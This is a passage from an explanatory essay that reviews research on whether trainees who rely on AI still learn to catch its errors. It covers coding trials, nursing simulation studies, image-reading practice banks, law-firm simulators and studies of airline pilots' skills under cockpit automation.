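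But a junior has to know what to ask. In *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association interview, Schwarcz argues that lawyers' adversarial training, including the habit of asking about counterarguments, is just what they need to use AI well. A first-year lawyer may not have that habit yet, and if she needs it before AI can teach her much, someone else will have to teach it to her. AI also can't make the real consequences of a mistake arrive sooner. A badly worded patent claim, for example, may do no harm until a competitor challenges the patent years later.

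Many of the juniors in the patent trial had probably learned to draft before they had much help from AI, since the trial began in May 2025 and "junior" included people with six years' experience. They also kept writing while they used the tool, which newer juniors may do less. At a conference in October 2026, current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta said that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents to human-drafted ones in blind tests, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. A firm that agrees with them has little commercial reason to let a junior write the first draft, so a junior there would start by correcting a kind of document she has never written.

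## Do programmers who learn with AI learn to find its bugs?

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) taught 52 programmers something small and new in half an hour, some with AI and some without, and tested them the same day. Those who had used AI learned less. The trial came from Anthropic, an AI company that sells coding tools, so the result runs against its commercial interest.

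### An hour with an unfamiliar library

The participants learned Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a website. None of them had used Trio before. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that kept printing while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones.

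Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of the participants a GPT-4o chat assistant in a sidebar. The assistant could see their code and write correct solutions to both tasks on request. The other half could use only the instructions and web search. Screen recordings confirmed that they followed this rule, which was worth checking because about a third of the people barred from AI in an early pilot had used it anyway.

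Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered concepts, predicting what code would do, and finding what was wrong with it. In Anthropic's summary of the trial, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of 0.738 SD that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.01). In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With only 26 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance.

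The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which matter most for a checker. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI got better at debugging because they had more of it to do. They encountered a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and some of the errors forced them to understand Trio. For example, Python issues a warning if a programmer starts an asynchronous function and forgets to wait for it.

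That explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned to break down the results by question type, and a 14-question quiz can include only a few questions of each type. Programmers answering a debugging question also know that there is a fault to find, while a checker has to decide whether there is one.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for seven years or longer. The trial therefore mainly tested experienced programmers learning one new tool, whereas a trainee has to learn the tool and the trade at the same time. The participants without AI did better at every level of experience.

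### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns:

| Pattern | How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
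| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegation | Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Began with questions, ended by handing over all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The table's top row is an average of only two people, so it is weak evidence that trainees should copy what they did. Quiz scores in the trial had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so the margin of error is nearly 30 points either way for an average of two people and about 20 for an average of four.

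People also chose their own pattern. The four who kept asking the assistant to fix their code may have scored 24% because they were already lost, and the seven who asked only about concepts may have been strong enough to manage the rest. Anthropic states that the analysis does not show that the patterns caused the scores. Yao likewise says that random assignment supports a causal claim about having the assistant, but that the contrast between patterns is only descriptive. Testing whether the patterns matter would take a trial that assigned people to a way of using AI, which is hard to do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the trials it reviews randomised the tool or the type of feedback, not how people thought while using it.

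The seven conceptual learners scored about the same as people with no assistant. Even at face value, this suggests only that some uses of AI don't harm learning, not that AI helps. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

### Whether the loss lasts, and whether speed makes up for it

The quiz came minutes after the task, but a trial with 55 programming students suggests that the gap would not have closed quickly. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI did better on the tasks (89% against 69%) but worse on an immediate test of what they remembered (41% against 53%). Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. Twelve of the 29 AI users could not recall a single line of the code, compared with one of the 26 others.

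A longer trial had a different result. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes ten sessions in which 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned Python with or without an AI code generator. The AI group did far better during training, by 1.67 SD, and about as well as the other group on an unaided test immediately afterwards. A week later it was slightly better at modifying code, though that difference was uncertain. Perhaps ten sessions gave the children enough practice to make up for the work the AI did for them, but the two trials differ in too many ways to be sure.

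In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but argues that they may still learn more overall because they get through more tasks. If AI users learned 75% as much from each task, they would have to do over a third more tasks to learn more overall. In the Trio trial, they saved less than a tenth of the time, which is far too little for that. Goedecke replies that half of them wasted time retyping the AI's code, and that the rest were about 25% faster. At best, that would let them break even.

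The calculation also assumes that learning accumulates from task to task. If a trainee hands the same difficult part to AI every time, she may have the same gap after three tasks as after one. Goedecke himself suspects that nothing replaces working through the code by hand.

He also objects that GPT-4o was an old model. But it could already solve both tasks completely, so a newer model would have changed little, except perhaps by giving users fewer errors to learn from.

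### Consultants who borrowed a skill

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group data-science problems well outside their own field in spring 2024: cleaning data in Python, answering statistics questions, and predicting football results. One group had GPT-4 and brief training in using it, while the other had training in using the websites that data scientists normally consult. The analysis covers the 487 people who completed two problems each.

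The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding than those without it, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 points higher on prediction. On coding, they came close to the firm's data scientists. Both groups of consultants then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the group that had used it earlier did no better than the other.

Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on. This fits the large gap between aided and unaided performance. But the other group had spent the session on the same problems, and ChatGPT users learned about as much as they did, so both groups may have learned something. In the Trio trial, by contrast, the AI users learned less than the comparison group. Five questions are also only a rough measure of what someone learned in a few hours.

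The statistics problem partly asked consultants to find mistakes in AI-written analysis. Those with ChatGPT scored higher on the problem as a whole, so AI may help people check AI while they have it. But the same consultants came away overrating it, which gives people less reason to check its output carefully. When shown four problems that GPT-4 could not solve, they put its chances of success 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the other group did.

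### Finding planted bugs

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, directly tested whether programmers could find bugs. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program by hand and another with a chat assistant, and read the description of a third without writing it. The researchers then planted four faults in each of the participant's own programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third. The faults were small, such as a minus for a plus or a count that was off by one. Participants did not know about this test in advance.

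| Code under review | Faults found | Share of marks that were wrong | Time per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2.4% | 33 seconds |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 3.4% | 42 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 12.7% | 87 seconds |

People therefore knew the code they had written with AI less well than code they had written alone, but much better than a stranger's. The difference between the first two rows is modest, at about a third of a fault per program, and the difference in time only just reached statistical significance.

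It also depends partly on memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their handwritten code because they remembered the original line, compared with 34% in the code written with AI. Programmers can't find a real AI bug by remembering the original line, because the bug is already there when they first see the code.

Most checkers review code they did not produce, like the people in the third row. Those people missed a third of the faults in a single short function, although they knew it contained some. They would probably miss a larger share in ordinary work, where faults are rarer.

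The same people did all three reviews, so the experiment can't show whether someone who learned to program with AI is worse at checking code than someone who learned without it. Nobody seems to have tested that yet.

### When an agent writes the code

All these trials used assistants that answer questions or supply code on request. Coding agents also edit the files, test the result and revise it. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to be worse for learning than the sidebar assistant in their trial, because the user has even less to do.

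The nearest evidence comes from *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), in which 54 computer science students built a web game resembling noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of five lines or fewer, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 SD lower when all the students then answered questions about their own code, such as what a certain part was for.

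Everyone then had to add features with only the restricted chatbot. The agent users did slightly better, but they had started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues accounted for that, the agent users did worse.

Students who reviewed the agent's changes more carefully tended to show better understanding. Those who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted them by sending the next prompt. But the careful reviewers also knew more at the start, and they still scored below the average chatbot user.

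The students answered mostly from memory, whereas a real reviewer has the code in front of her, so the results probably exaggerate the disadvantage. But the agent ran on GPT-4.1, an older model, and its users sent it about six prompts each. A trainee whose agent needs only one prompt would have fewer chances to think about the code. How much she would learn in a year of working that way is unknown.

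### Months of real work

Few long studies test skill. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed professional engineers for six months, notes that controlled experiments usually last one session and that field experiments lasting several months have counted completed tasks. Those counts measure the work programmers do with AI rather than their skill.

Studies of university courses last longer than experiments, but their results are harder to interpret. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes a first programming course that permitted AI and added interviews about students' code. Exam scores stayed within about 2.5% of those from two earlier semesters, and none of the differences was statistically significant. That is mildly reassuring, but the course changed its teaching at the same time, so the interviews may have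 offset some harm from the AI. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) followed a Python course from 2023 to 2025, but all three classes had AI, so the study has no comparison class without it.

Junior developers themselves worry about how AI affects their learning. *Verification-Conditioned Use*, based on interviews with thirteen interns and juniors in Brazil, describes a "formative paradox" in which AI makes their learning shallower just as employers begin to ask for the critical judgment that deeper learning builds. The interviewees tried to protect themselves by refusing code they did not understand and by practising without AI. Those habits may be hard to keep under deadlines, since some teams already set deadlines on the assumption that juniors use AI. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), based on interviews with juniors and seniors in Korea, is similarly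 pessimistic. These accounts, like physicians' worries about deskilling, don't measure skill.

More experienced developers report more positive experiences. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. In 37% of the answers, people described work that had been out of reach, and some said they had learned new skills while doing it. But Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge. The survey can't show how many already have, because it asked only about gains, and fewer than a quarter of respondents had five years' experience or less.

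### A bug that passes its tests

Software should be a good field for learning from mistakes. A compiler, the program that translates code into a form a machine can run, catches many errors within seconds, and tests soon show whether a function gives the expected answers. This is close to the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought skill requires. Trainees who use AI get less of this feedback because AI code so often works the first time. In the Trio trial, ten of the twelve people who finished both tasks without an error had AI.

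Fast feedback helps with the bugs it exposes. The 917 students in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* worked with AI code that could contain planted bugs, and about 90% of their 2,636 sessions ended in success. Most of those bugs were small, local changes, the kind that running the code can reveal. But people can also stop looking for bugs once the tests pass. Ten of the developers Oertel and colleagues interviewed had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one of them said "tests pass, zap, done".

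Some faults produce no early feedback at all. The following example is invented, but the flaw in it comes from *AegisAsync* (2026), whose authors collected 1,787 bugs in asynchronous Python software. A company wants to move old customer records to an archive, and an AI system writes this:

```
async def copy_records(customer):
    try:
        await send_to_archive(customer)
    except asyncio.CancelledError:
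        await log("copy cancelled", customer)

async def move_records(customer):
    await copy_records(customer)
    await delete_originals(customer)
```

`copy_records` copies a customer's records, and `move_records` deletes the originals once the copy is done. If the system cancels the job during the copy, Python raises an error at the line where the program is waiting. The code catches and logs that error, which looks like good practice. But `copy_records` then returns normally, so `move_records` deletes the originals even though they were only partly copied.

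A test will pass if the copy succeeds, or if the archive is full, because a full archive raises a different error that stops both functions. A test that cancels the copy and looks for the log entry will also pass. Only a test that cancels the copy halfway and then checks that the originals still exist would fail. Adding `raise` on a new line after the log entry fixes the bug by passing the cancellation on.

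To reject this code, a reviewer has to know that Python delivers a cancellation as an error, and that a function that catches the error and returns normally appears to have succeeded. The Trio quiz tested this kind of knowledge. She also has to check what the calling function does next, and in a real system that function may be in another file. She has to know, too, that cancellations are routine here, perhaps because the company restarts the service whenever it releases a new version.

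Experience with a different tool could mislead her. In Trio, a cancellation also interrupts the next step that waits, so equivalent code would probably leave the records intact. *A Design Space Exploration of Async/Await* (2026) gives an example of an asynchronous pattern whose behaviour varies across seven languages and runtimes.

If she approves the code, she may not find out for a long time that she was wrong. Suppose the copying takes ten minutes a day and the company restarts the service once a week at a random time. A restart will interrupt a copy about once every 144 weeks, or nearly three years, and someone still has to notice that the records are missing. Security flaws can also stay hidden until an attacker finds them.

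Another AI system might catch a bug before a human checker does. In the experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer found every textbook error, such as a loop that ran one step too far, but its detection rate for bugs that required knowledge of the field ranged from 0% to 100%. Each experiment used only five functions, and newer models may do better. If the pattern holds, human checkers will mostly face bugs that depend on knowing the particular system and business, which is the knowledge trainees have least of.

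Poor design can take even longer to show, because it causes problems when someone has to change the program. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 151 participants, nearly all professionals. Some added a feature to a web application with or without AI, and others then had to extend the result without AI. Code written with AI was neither significantly slower to extend nor significantly worse afterwards. This is good evidence that AI code is not always hard to maintain, but the experiment covered only one round of changes and took place in late 2024, before agents were common.

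Choudhuri and colleagues cite a less encouraging study of projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor. The projects sped up at first, but their code grew more complex, which contributed to a later slowdown. A trainee on such a project could see her tests pass for months before anyone discovered that the design was poor.

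## Can simulated cases replace real ones?

Simulation can provide the quick, clear feedback that live checking seldom gives, because the trainer already knows the answer. A trainee who approves the archive code in live work might wait nearly three years to learn that it deletes records. With the same code as a practice case, she could find out within a minute, and no customer would lose anything.

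A trainer can also choose the cases. Acute coronary syndrome is uncommon among patients with chest pain, but a resident using a case bank can see ten cases in an afternoon, alongside the harmless conditions that most resemble it. *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* notes that doctors often don't become expert readers from the X-rays they happen to see at the bedside. A digital library can hold hundreds of images with verified diagnoses, and each doctor can practise on the kind she gets wrong.

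The doubtful part is transfer, meaning whether a skill practised on constructed or archived cases carries over to real work.

### Nursing students who spent half their hours in simulation

The strongest evidence on transfer comes from nursing. *The NCSBN National Simulation Study* (Hayden, Smiley and colleagues, 2014) randomly assigned 847 students at ten American nursing schools to different amounts of simulation for two years. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing ran the trial because schools were asking its member boards for permission to replace some hospital hours. Hospital placements were scarce, and the boards worried that students on the wards spent too much time watching.

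One group could spend at most 10% of its clinical hours in simulation. The others spent 25% or 50%, with each hour of simulation replacing an hour with patients. In a typical exercise, two students nursed a computerised mannequin or an actor, another student played a relative, and the rest watched. A trained instructor then led a discussion of what the students had done and why.

| | Up to 10% simulation | 25% simulation | 50% simulation |
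|---|---|---|---|
| Students who completed the study | 218 of 268 | 236 of 293 | 212 of 286 |
| Average score on the final knowledge test | 69.1% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| Passed the licensing examination first time | 88.4% | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| Manager's rating after six months in a first job (out of 10) | 8.60 | 8.37 | 8.55 |

None of the differences in scores, pass rates or ratings was statistically significant. A modest loss is still possible, since the true pass rate with 50% simulation could be anywhere from 7.5 points lower to 5 points higher than with 10%.

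The managers' ratings measure transfer to real work, but not very well. The managers knew how each nurse had trained, and the nurses had to forward the survey to them. Hayden and colleagues received usable six-month ratings for 242 nurses, little more than a third of those who had completed the study, and weaker nurses may have been less likely to pass the survey on. Students in the 50% group were also more likely to withdraw (about 19%, compared with 9% of those who had the least simulation), so those who stayed may have been the ones whom simulation suited.

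Two smaller results give some reason for caution. After six months at work, nurses from the 50% group rated their own readiness at 7.76 out of 10, compared with 7.39 for the group with the least simulation, but their managers saw no such difference. Simulation may therefore raise confidence more than skill, which would be a drawback in training checkers. Only 5% of the 50% group had been put in charge of a shift by then, compared with 21% of the group with the least simulation. Hayden and colleagues could not account for differences between workplaces, so this gap may have nothing to do with the nurses' ability.

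Still, this is good evidence that simulation can replace a large part of practical training, though not all of it, because every student still spent at least half of their clinical hours with real patients. A first-year lawyer whose firm has handed every lease to an AI system has no real leases to practice on. The schools also had trained instructors and carefully prepared exercises, so the results may not apply to a firm that buys software without either.

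### Bigger effects in weaker studies

Reviews that combine many studies make simulation look far better than the nursing trial does. *The Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Versus Patient‐Based Clinical Education in Nursing* (Prothero, Abdulmohdi and colleagues, 2026) covers 42 studies comparing simulation with teaching on real patients. In the 21 studies whose results could be combined for simulation alone, simulation was ahead by an average of 0.96 SD. That would put the average simulation student above about 83% of those who learned from patients.

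This is hard to believe as a general result. The studies' results varied widely, many studies did not assign students at random, and small studies with disappointing results seem to be missing. Prothero and colleagues rate the evidence as very low quality and treat the average as showing only the direction of the effect. Their table lists one study in which students' median score for practical skill was 88.6 with clinical practice, 81.5 with actors playing patients and 73.1 in a skills laboratory, although they conclude that no study found simulation worse. The nursing boards' trial deserves more weight than this average. It was the largest study in the review, though not part of the average, and it found almost no difference.

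None of the 42 studies measured what happened to patients or how the students performed in the long term. They typically assessed students at the end of a course, with a knowledge test or a staged examination.

*Technology-enhanced simulation for healthcare professionals* (Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook, 2023) combined 59 randomised trials with doctors, nurses and students, and found an advantage of 0.80 SD for simulation training. It excluded trials that tested people in the simulator, so the result includes some transfer, to real patients in some trials and to animals or cadavers in others. The advantage was larger for how well people performed procedures (1.16 SD) than for what they knew (0.55 SD). It was also larger when training took more than one day, though that comparison is uncertain.

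But the comparison groups in these trials had conventional teaching on the same topic, such as lectures. People who have practised a procedure can be expected to do it better than people who have only heard about it. The results therefore don't help a law firm much in choosing between practice leases and real ones. Participants were also tested immediately after the training.

Evidence that skills learned in simulation last and transfer to real work is thinner. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* reports that nursing studies of transfer mostly rely on short-term measures or people's own opinions. But it also reports that simulations working nurses do in their own wards seem to improve and maintain skill in acute care. In chest surgery, *From Thoracotomy to Robotic Platforms in Thoracic Surgery* cites a count of 33 simulators, fewer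 than half of which had any evidence of validity, such as experienced surgeons scoring higher on them than novices. Even that evidence would not show that practice on a simulator improves performance in real operations.

### Banks of archived images

Unlike a mannequin, an archived X-ray or photograph is almost the same as what a doctor examines at work. This makes image reading well suited to simulation, and a trainee can get through many cases quickly.

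*Improving Skin Cancer Diagnostics Through a Mobile App* tested a large bank of skin images on 115 primary care doctors. Three quarters of them, chosen at random, had access to a quiz app for eight days. They spent an average of 2 hours 26 minutes on the quizzes and another 41 minutes reading. Their average score on a 12-question test rose from 52.0% to 66.4%. That is less than two extra correct answers, but a good result for about three hours of study. The second test came eight days after the training ended, so the gain lasted at least that long. The trial did not measure whether the doctors also became better at diagnosing their own patients.

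In *Perceptual learning modules in undergraduate dermatology teaching* (Salava and Salmela, 2022), 39 Finnish students worked through sets of skin images before, during and at the end of a dermatology course. Their accuracy and speed improved, but the course was also teaching them dermatology, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the image sets. The study again tested performance on images, not on patients.

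Skills probably transfer more easily here than in most fields because the practice task and the real task are so alike. The remaining differences could still matter. A doctor at work has to decide which mole to photograph, and she can't assume, as she could in a practice set, that every case will be difficult.

### What players learned from chess computers

Chess offers a much larger test of artificial practice, with results measured in real competition. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games, taking advantage of the fact that chess computers reached different players at different times in the 1970s and 1980s. Players who gained access to the computers improved in tournaments against people, apparently because the computers made up for a shortage of human practice opponents.

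The machines were imperfect substitutes, however. They did not make the peculiar mistakes that people make, so players who trained with them did not learn to exploit those mistakes.

Checkers could have the reverse problem. A lawyer who learns to review by correcting other juniors' drafts may be poorly prepared to find the one wrong entry in a fluent AI summary. The chess result is observational, and exploiting an opponent's blunder differs from noticing an error in a document. But it does support designing practice around errors from the source that people will face at work. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*, Gaessler and Piezunka advise combining AI practice with human partners and real experience.

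### Practising on flawed AI output

Checking AI output should be easier to simulate than nursing, because a saved lease and its AI summary are exactly what a checker would have on her screen. The trainer only needs to know which summaries are wrong.

An editorial from the University of Missouri proposes such exercises for medical students. According to BMJ Group's *Overreliance on AI risks eroding new and future doctors’ critical thinking*, each case would mix correct AI answers with deliberately flawed ones. Students would accept, amend or reject each answer and justify their decision using primary sources.

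The first-year lawyer might get ten lease summaries, not knowing how many are wrong. If she rejects the one that says "none" under "change of control", she has to cite clause 14 and the definition that makes a sale of shares count as a transfer. If she didn't have to justify her rejections, she could do fairly well by rejecting whatever looked odd, without opening the lease. Some of the summaries are correct so that she also learns when to leave the AI's work as it is.

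The editorial proposes this but reports no trial. In programming, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* comes closest to a trial, but the students' high success rate with planted bugs was measured during the exercise and doesn't show whether they later found more bugs in code without planted ones. Alemdag and colleagues found a small average benefit from studying erroneous examples, which is a reason to expect only modest gains unless learners have to explain the errors.

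Some hospitals may already have the material for a better exercise. For example, the chest X-rays that Savardi and colleagues gave to radiology residents have both an AI system's scores and scores that five specialists agreed on. A teacher can compare the two to find the AI's real errors instead of inventing some. The residents saw examples of the system's output before they began, and they asked for its help more often on mild and moderate cases than on severe ones. To turn the study into training, a teacher would tell each resident after every image how far her score and the AI's were from the specialists' score, then test her later on new images.

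### What a case bank leaves out

A trainer can plant only errors that someone has thought of. A partner who doesn't know that a share sale may count as a transfer will never put that mistake into an exercise. Collecting errors that AI systems have made helps, but a firm can collect only the ones somebody caught. The collection will omit wrong summaries that everyone approved, though trainees could learn most from those. Firms can find some of them later through complaints and lawsuits, or by having several experts check a sample independently, as the five radiologists did.

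Another difficulty is the share of cases that contain errors. A bank in which half of the summaries are wrong gives trainees plenty of practice in finding errors, but it also teaches them to expect errors. At work, where perhaps one summary in a hundred is wrong, they may object too often in the first weeks and then, having found nothing, too rarely. The research on rare targets suggests that people are more willing to report an error when they encounter errors more often.

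Cases with nothing wrong are also worth practising for their own sake. *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* used a bank of X-rays with the same proportion of normal images as ordinary practice. The abnormal images were harder on average, but some normal ones were among the hardest of all, and less expert learners were worse at recognising normal images. The study recommends including more normal images in at least some teaching collections. For a checker of AI output, the equivalent of a hard normal X-ray is a summary that looks strange but is correct.

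AI systems also change faster than anyone can write and verify several hundred cases. A case bank built from last year's model might train a lawyer to look for invented court decisions when the new model's usual error is misreading a definition. A narrow system that scores X-rays may stay the same for years, so cases based on its errors may stay useful for longer. For chatbots and coding agents, trainers would do well to favour errors that come from the difficulty of the work, since a definition twenty pages away will still be easy to miss whichever model reads the lease.

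### The simulators that firms are buying

Law and accounting firms have started using simulators without waiting for this evidence. The best documented is DepoSim, which the legal training company AltaClaro built with Verbit, a transcription company. It lets lawyers practise depositions, the questioning of witnesses under oath before a trial. LawNext's *AltaClaro and Verbit Launch DepoSim, an AI-Powered Deposition Simulator for Litigators* (2026) explains that firms used to hire actors or send associates on courses, which was so expensive that a junior might have very few practice depositions before facing a real witness.

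In DepoSim, lawyers practice depositions with AI agents playing the witness and others in the room. The lawyer can choose a hostile, talkative or evasive witness, and about 20 other AI agents then assess some 40 aspects of the lawyer's performance, according to Ynetnews' *New AI platform lets attorneys practice depositions with virtual witnesses*. At launch, DepoSim offered only a straightforward civil case, Above the Law reported. Orrick, Taft, Brownstein and Littler have since used it to train associates, according to Campisi's *A Different Kind of Pilot*. A notice of the same title on Littler's website confirms that the firm uses DepoSim to prepare associates for different personalities.

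The published results measure satisfaction. In a five-week pilot at six firms, people logged more than 160 hours, 97% strongly agreed that DepoSim was valuable for training, and 94% said they would use it again. Legal IT Insider's *AltaClaro and Verbit launch DepoSim for simulated deposition training* (2026) adds that participants included partners and staff responsible for innovation and professional development, as well as associates. The 97% therefore doesn't reflect trainees' views alone, and even trainees can't easily tell whether an enjoyable exercise has made them better with a real witness.

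One partner in the pilot told Above the Law that the feedback was more comprehensive and specific than any they had received from attorneys. That is an advantage if the feedback is correct, but a deposition has no set of correct answers to check it against. An AI system that misjudges a line of questioning could teach the same mistake to every associate who uses it. Mis-skilling is a particular danger when AI both creates the case and assesses the trainee's performance.

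The accounting firm KPMG has a more ambitious plan for its simulator, TaxSIM. It describes the tool as a way for staff to develop judgment by working through many fast simulated cases and preparing fewer tax returns from scratch. *KPMG Is Testing a New AI-Powered Tax Simulation Tool* (2026) reports that the firm intended to give 10,000 tax staff access later that year. Ann Holley, who leads KPMG's American tax practice, told CFO Brew in *KPMG’s accounting simulator frees new hires from grunt work* that new employees now have to grasp the finer points of tax law and build client relationships sooner.

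Deloitte has also rebuilt its audit training, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter on work and education. The newsletter grouped the scheme with TaxSIM and DepoSim, and reported in September 2026 that the only published figures for any of them measured satisfaction. It suggested that buyers ask for trainees to be tested without AI after 90 days, with separate results for juniors and seniors, as in Autor's patent trial. That would be a great improvement, though a firm that wants checkers should also ask for a test of catching errors. DepoSim trains people to question witnesses, and KPMG presents TaxSIM as practice in tax work, so neither mainly teaches people to find errors in AI output.

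KPMG is unusually well placed to find out whether its simulator works because it has 10,000 tax staff. It could give a randomly chosen half of them access six months before the rest and then test everyone on the same AI-prepared returns.

### How many practice cases would it take?

Suppose the first-year lawyer would once have summarised 400 leases in her first year, at two hours each, and an AI system now does them all. Her firm replaces them with practice cases that take 15 minutes: ten to check an AI summary against the lease, and five to read what she missed. The number she needs depends on how much a practice case teaches compared with a real lease:

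practice cases = real cases lost ÷ value of a practice case relative to a real one

| What one practice case teaches | Practice cases needed | Hours at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| As much as a real lease | 400 | 100 |
| Half as much | 800 | 200 |
| One eighth as much | 3,200 | 800 |

In the bottom row, she practises for as long as she would have spent on the real leases, so the firm saves no training time. The nursing trial replaced clinical work with simulation hour for hour, so it supports the bottom row better than the top one. Replacing 800 hours of real work with 100 hours of simulation assumes a ratio that Hayden and colleagues did not test.

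But she may not need to replace all 400 leases. If 300 of them came from familiar templates and nobody corrected her summaries, she may have learned from only 100. Replacing those one for one would take 25 hours, or about half an hour a week.

Practicing on images takes less time. In the study of children's X-rays, learners spent about 28 seconds on each abnormal image. If feedback takes about as long again, a trainee could replace 1,000 lost X-rays in about 17 hours, or 33 if she learned half as much from each practice image as from a real one. More complicated scans take longer, but a trainee may need fewer of them. *Prostate MRI learning curves* found that trainees reached a level suitable for supervised reporting after about 75 cases. At an assumed 20 minutes each, that is 25 hours. The cases were all routine, though, so 75 would not make a trainee an expert or prepare her for an unexpected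 finding elsewhere in the scan.

Training takes longer when errors are rare. If the firm wants the lawyer to meet 50 wrong summaries and keeps the error rate at a realistic 1%, she has to work through 5,000 cases, which takes 1,250 hours. With errors in 20% of the cases, she needs only 250, or about 63 hours, but she gets used to finding an error in every fifth summary. One compromise is to give her 400 cases, with errors in 20% of the first 200 and 3% of the rest. She would meet 46 errors in 100 hours, and the second half would teach her to keep looking when nearly all the summaries are right.

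## Does practice with AI switched off work?

A hospital or law firm can have trainees do some of its real cases without AI instead of building artificial ones. This removes the doubt about whether skill transfers from artificial cases, but the work takes longer while a patient or client waits for the result.

*Flight rules for clinical AI*, by clinicians and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, proposes the strictest scheme, in which trainees don't use AI until they have basic competence. The theory is that people who can already reason alone will use AI to support their thinking rather than replace it. Verdonk (2026), in *Why Medical Education Without Artificial Intelligence Still Matters*, also wants medical schools to define thresholds for proficiency without AI. An examination that prohibits AI could serve as such a threshold.

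Regular sessions without AI would come later, to keep the skill in use. *Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes that practising clinicians handle a quota of cases without AI. Their results would also show whether anyone's skill was slipping. Verdonk, who works at a French military research institute, proposes exercises in working without AI, partly because doctors in war zones and disasters can't count on having it.

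An attempt-first rule requires trainees to record their own answer to every case before seeing the AI's. Nguyen argues that judgment forms during the first awkward attempt to explain a patient's symptoms. Trainees who always start from an AI system's list of diagnoses practice comparing answers but not producing them.

All three publications are opinion pieces that don't test their proposals. Much of the evidence comes from aviation.

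### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away their automation piece by piece. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, almost three quarters of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which calculates the route and tracks the plane's progress along it.

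The pilots' physical flying skills held up reasonably well. They made few serious errors when they flew by hand from the basic instruments, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised this way.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. All of them had once learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it, but only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. They remembered how to operate the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next.

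The final test was closest to a checker's job. The researchers secretly made some instruments give false readings and turned off the system that normally warns of such faults. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. But only 11 looked at the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 slowed the plane until the stall warning went off. Seven pilots had at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training, and they did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which doesn't prepare pilots for others.

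The study had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation, so the researchers had to infer which skills had faded. Sixteen pilots are also too few to rule out a benefit from practice. Still, the contrast between steering and navigating is large and appeared within the same pilots.

Attention may explain part of it. The more often pilots' thoughts strayed from the flight, the more navigation errors they made, and this accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between them. Casner and colleagues therefore suggest either practicing more without the computer or following its work more actively while it is on. They doubt the second is realistic, because people find it hard to keep their minds on a system that rarely fails.

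### Regulators recommend practice but no amount

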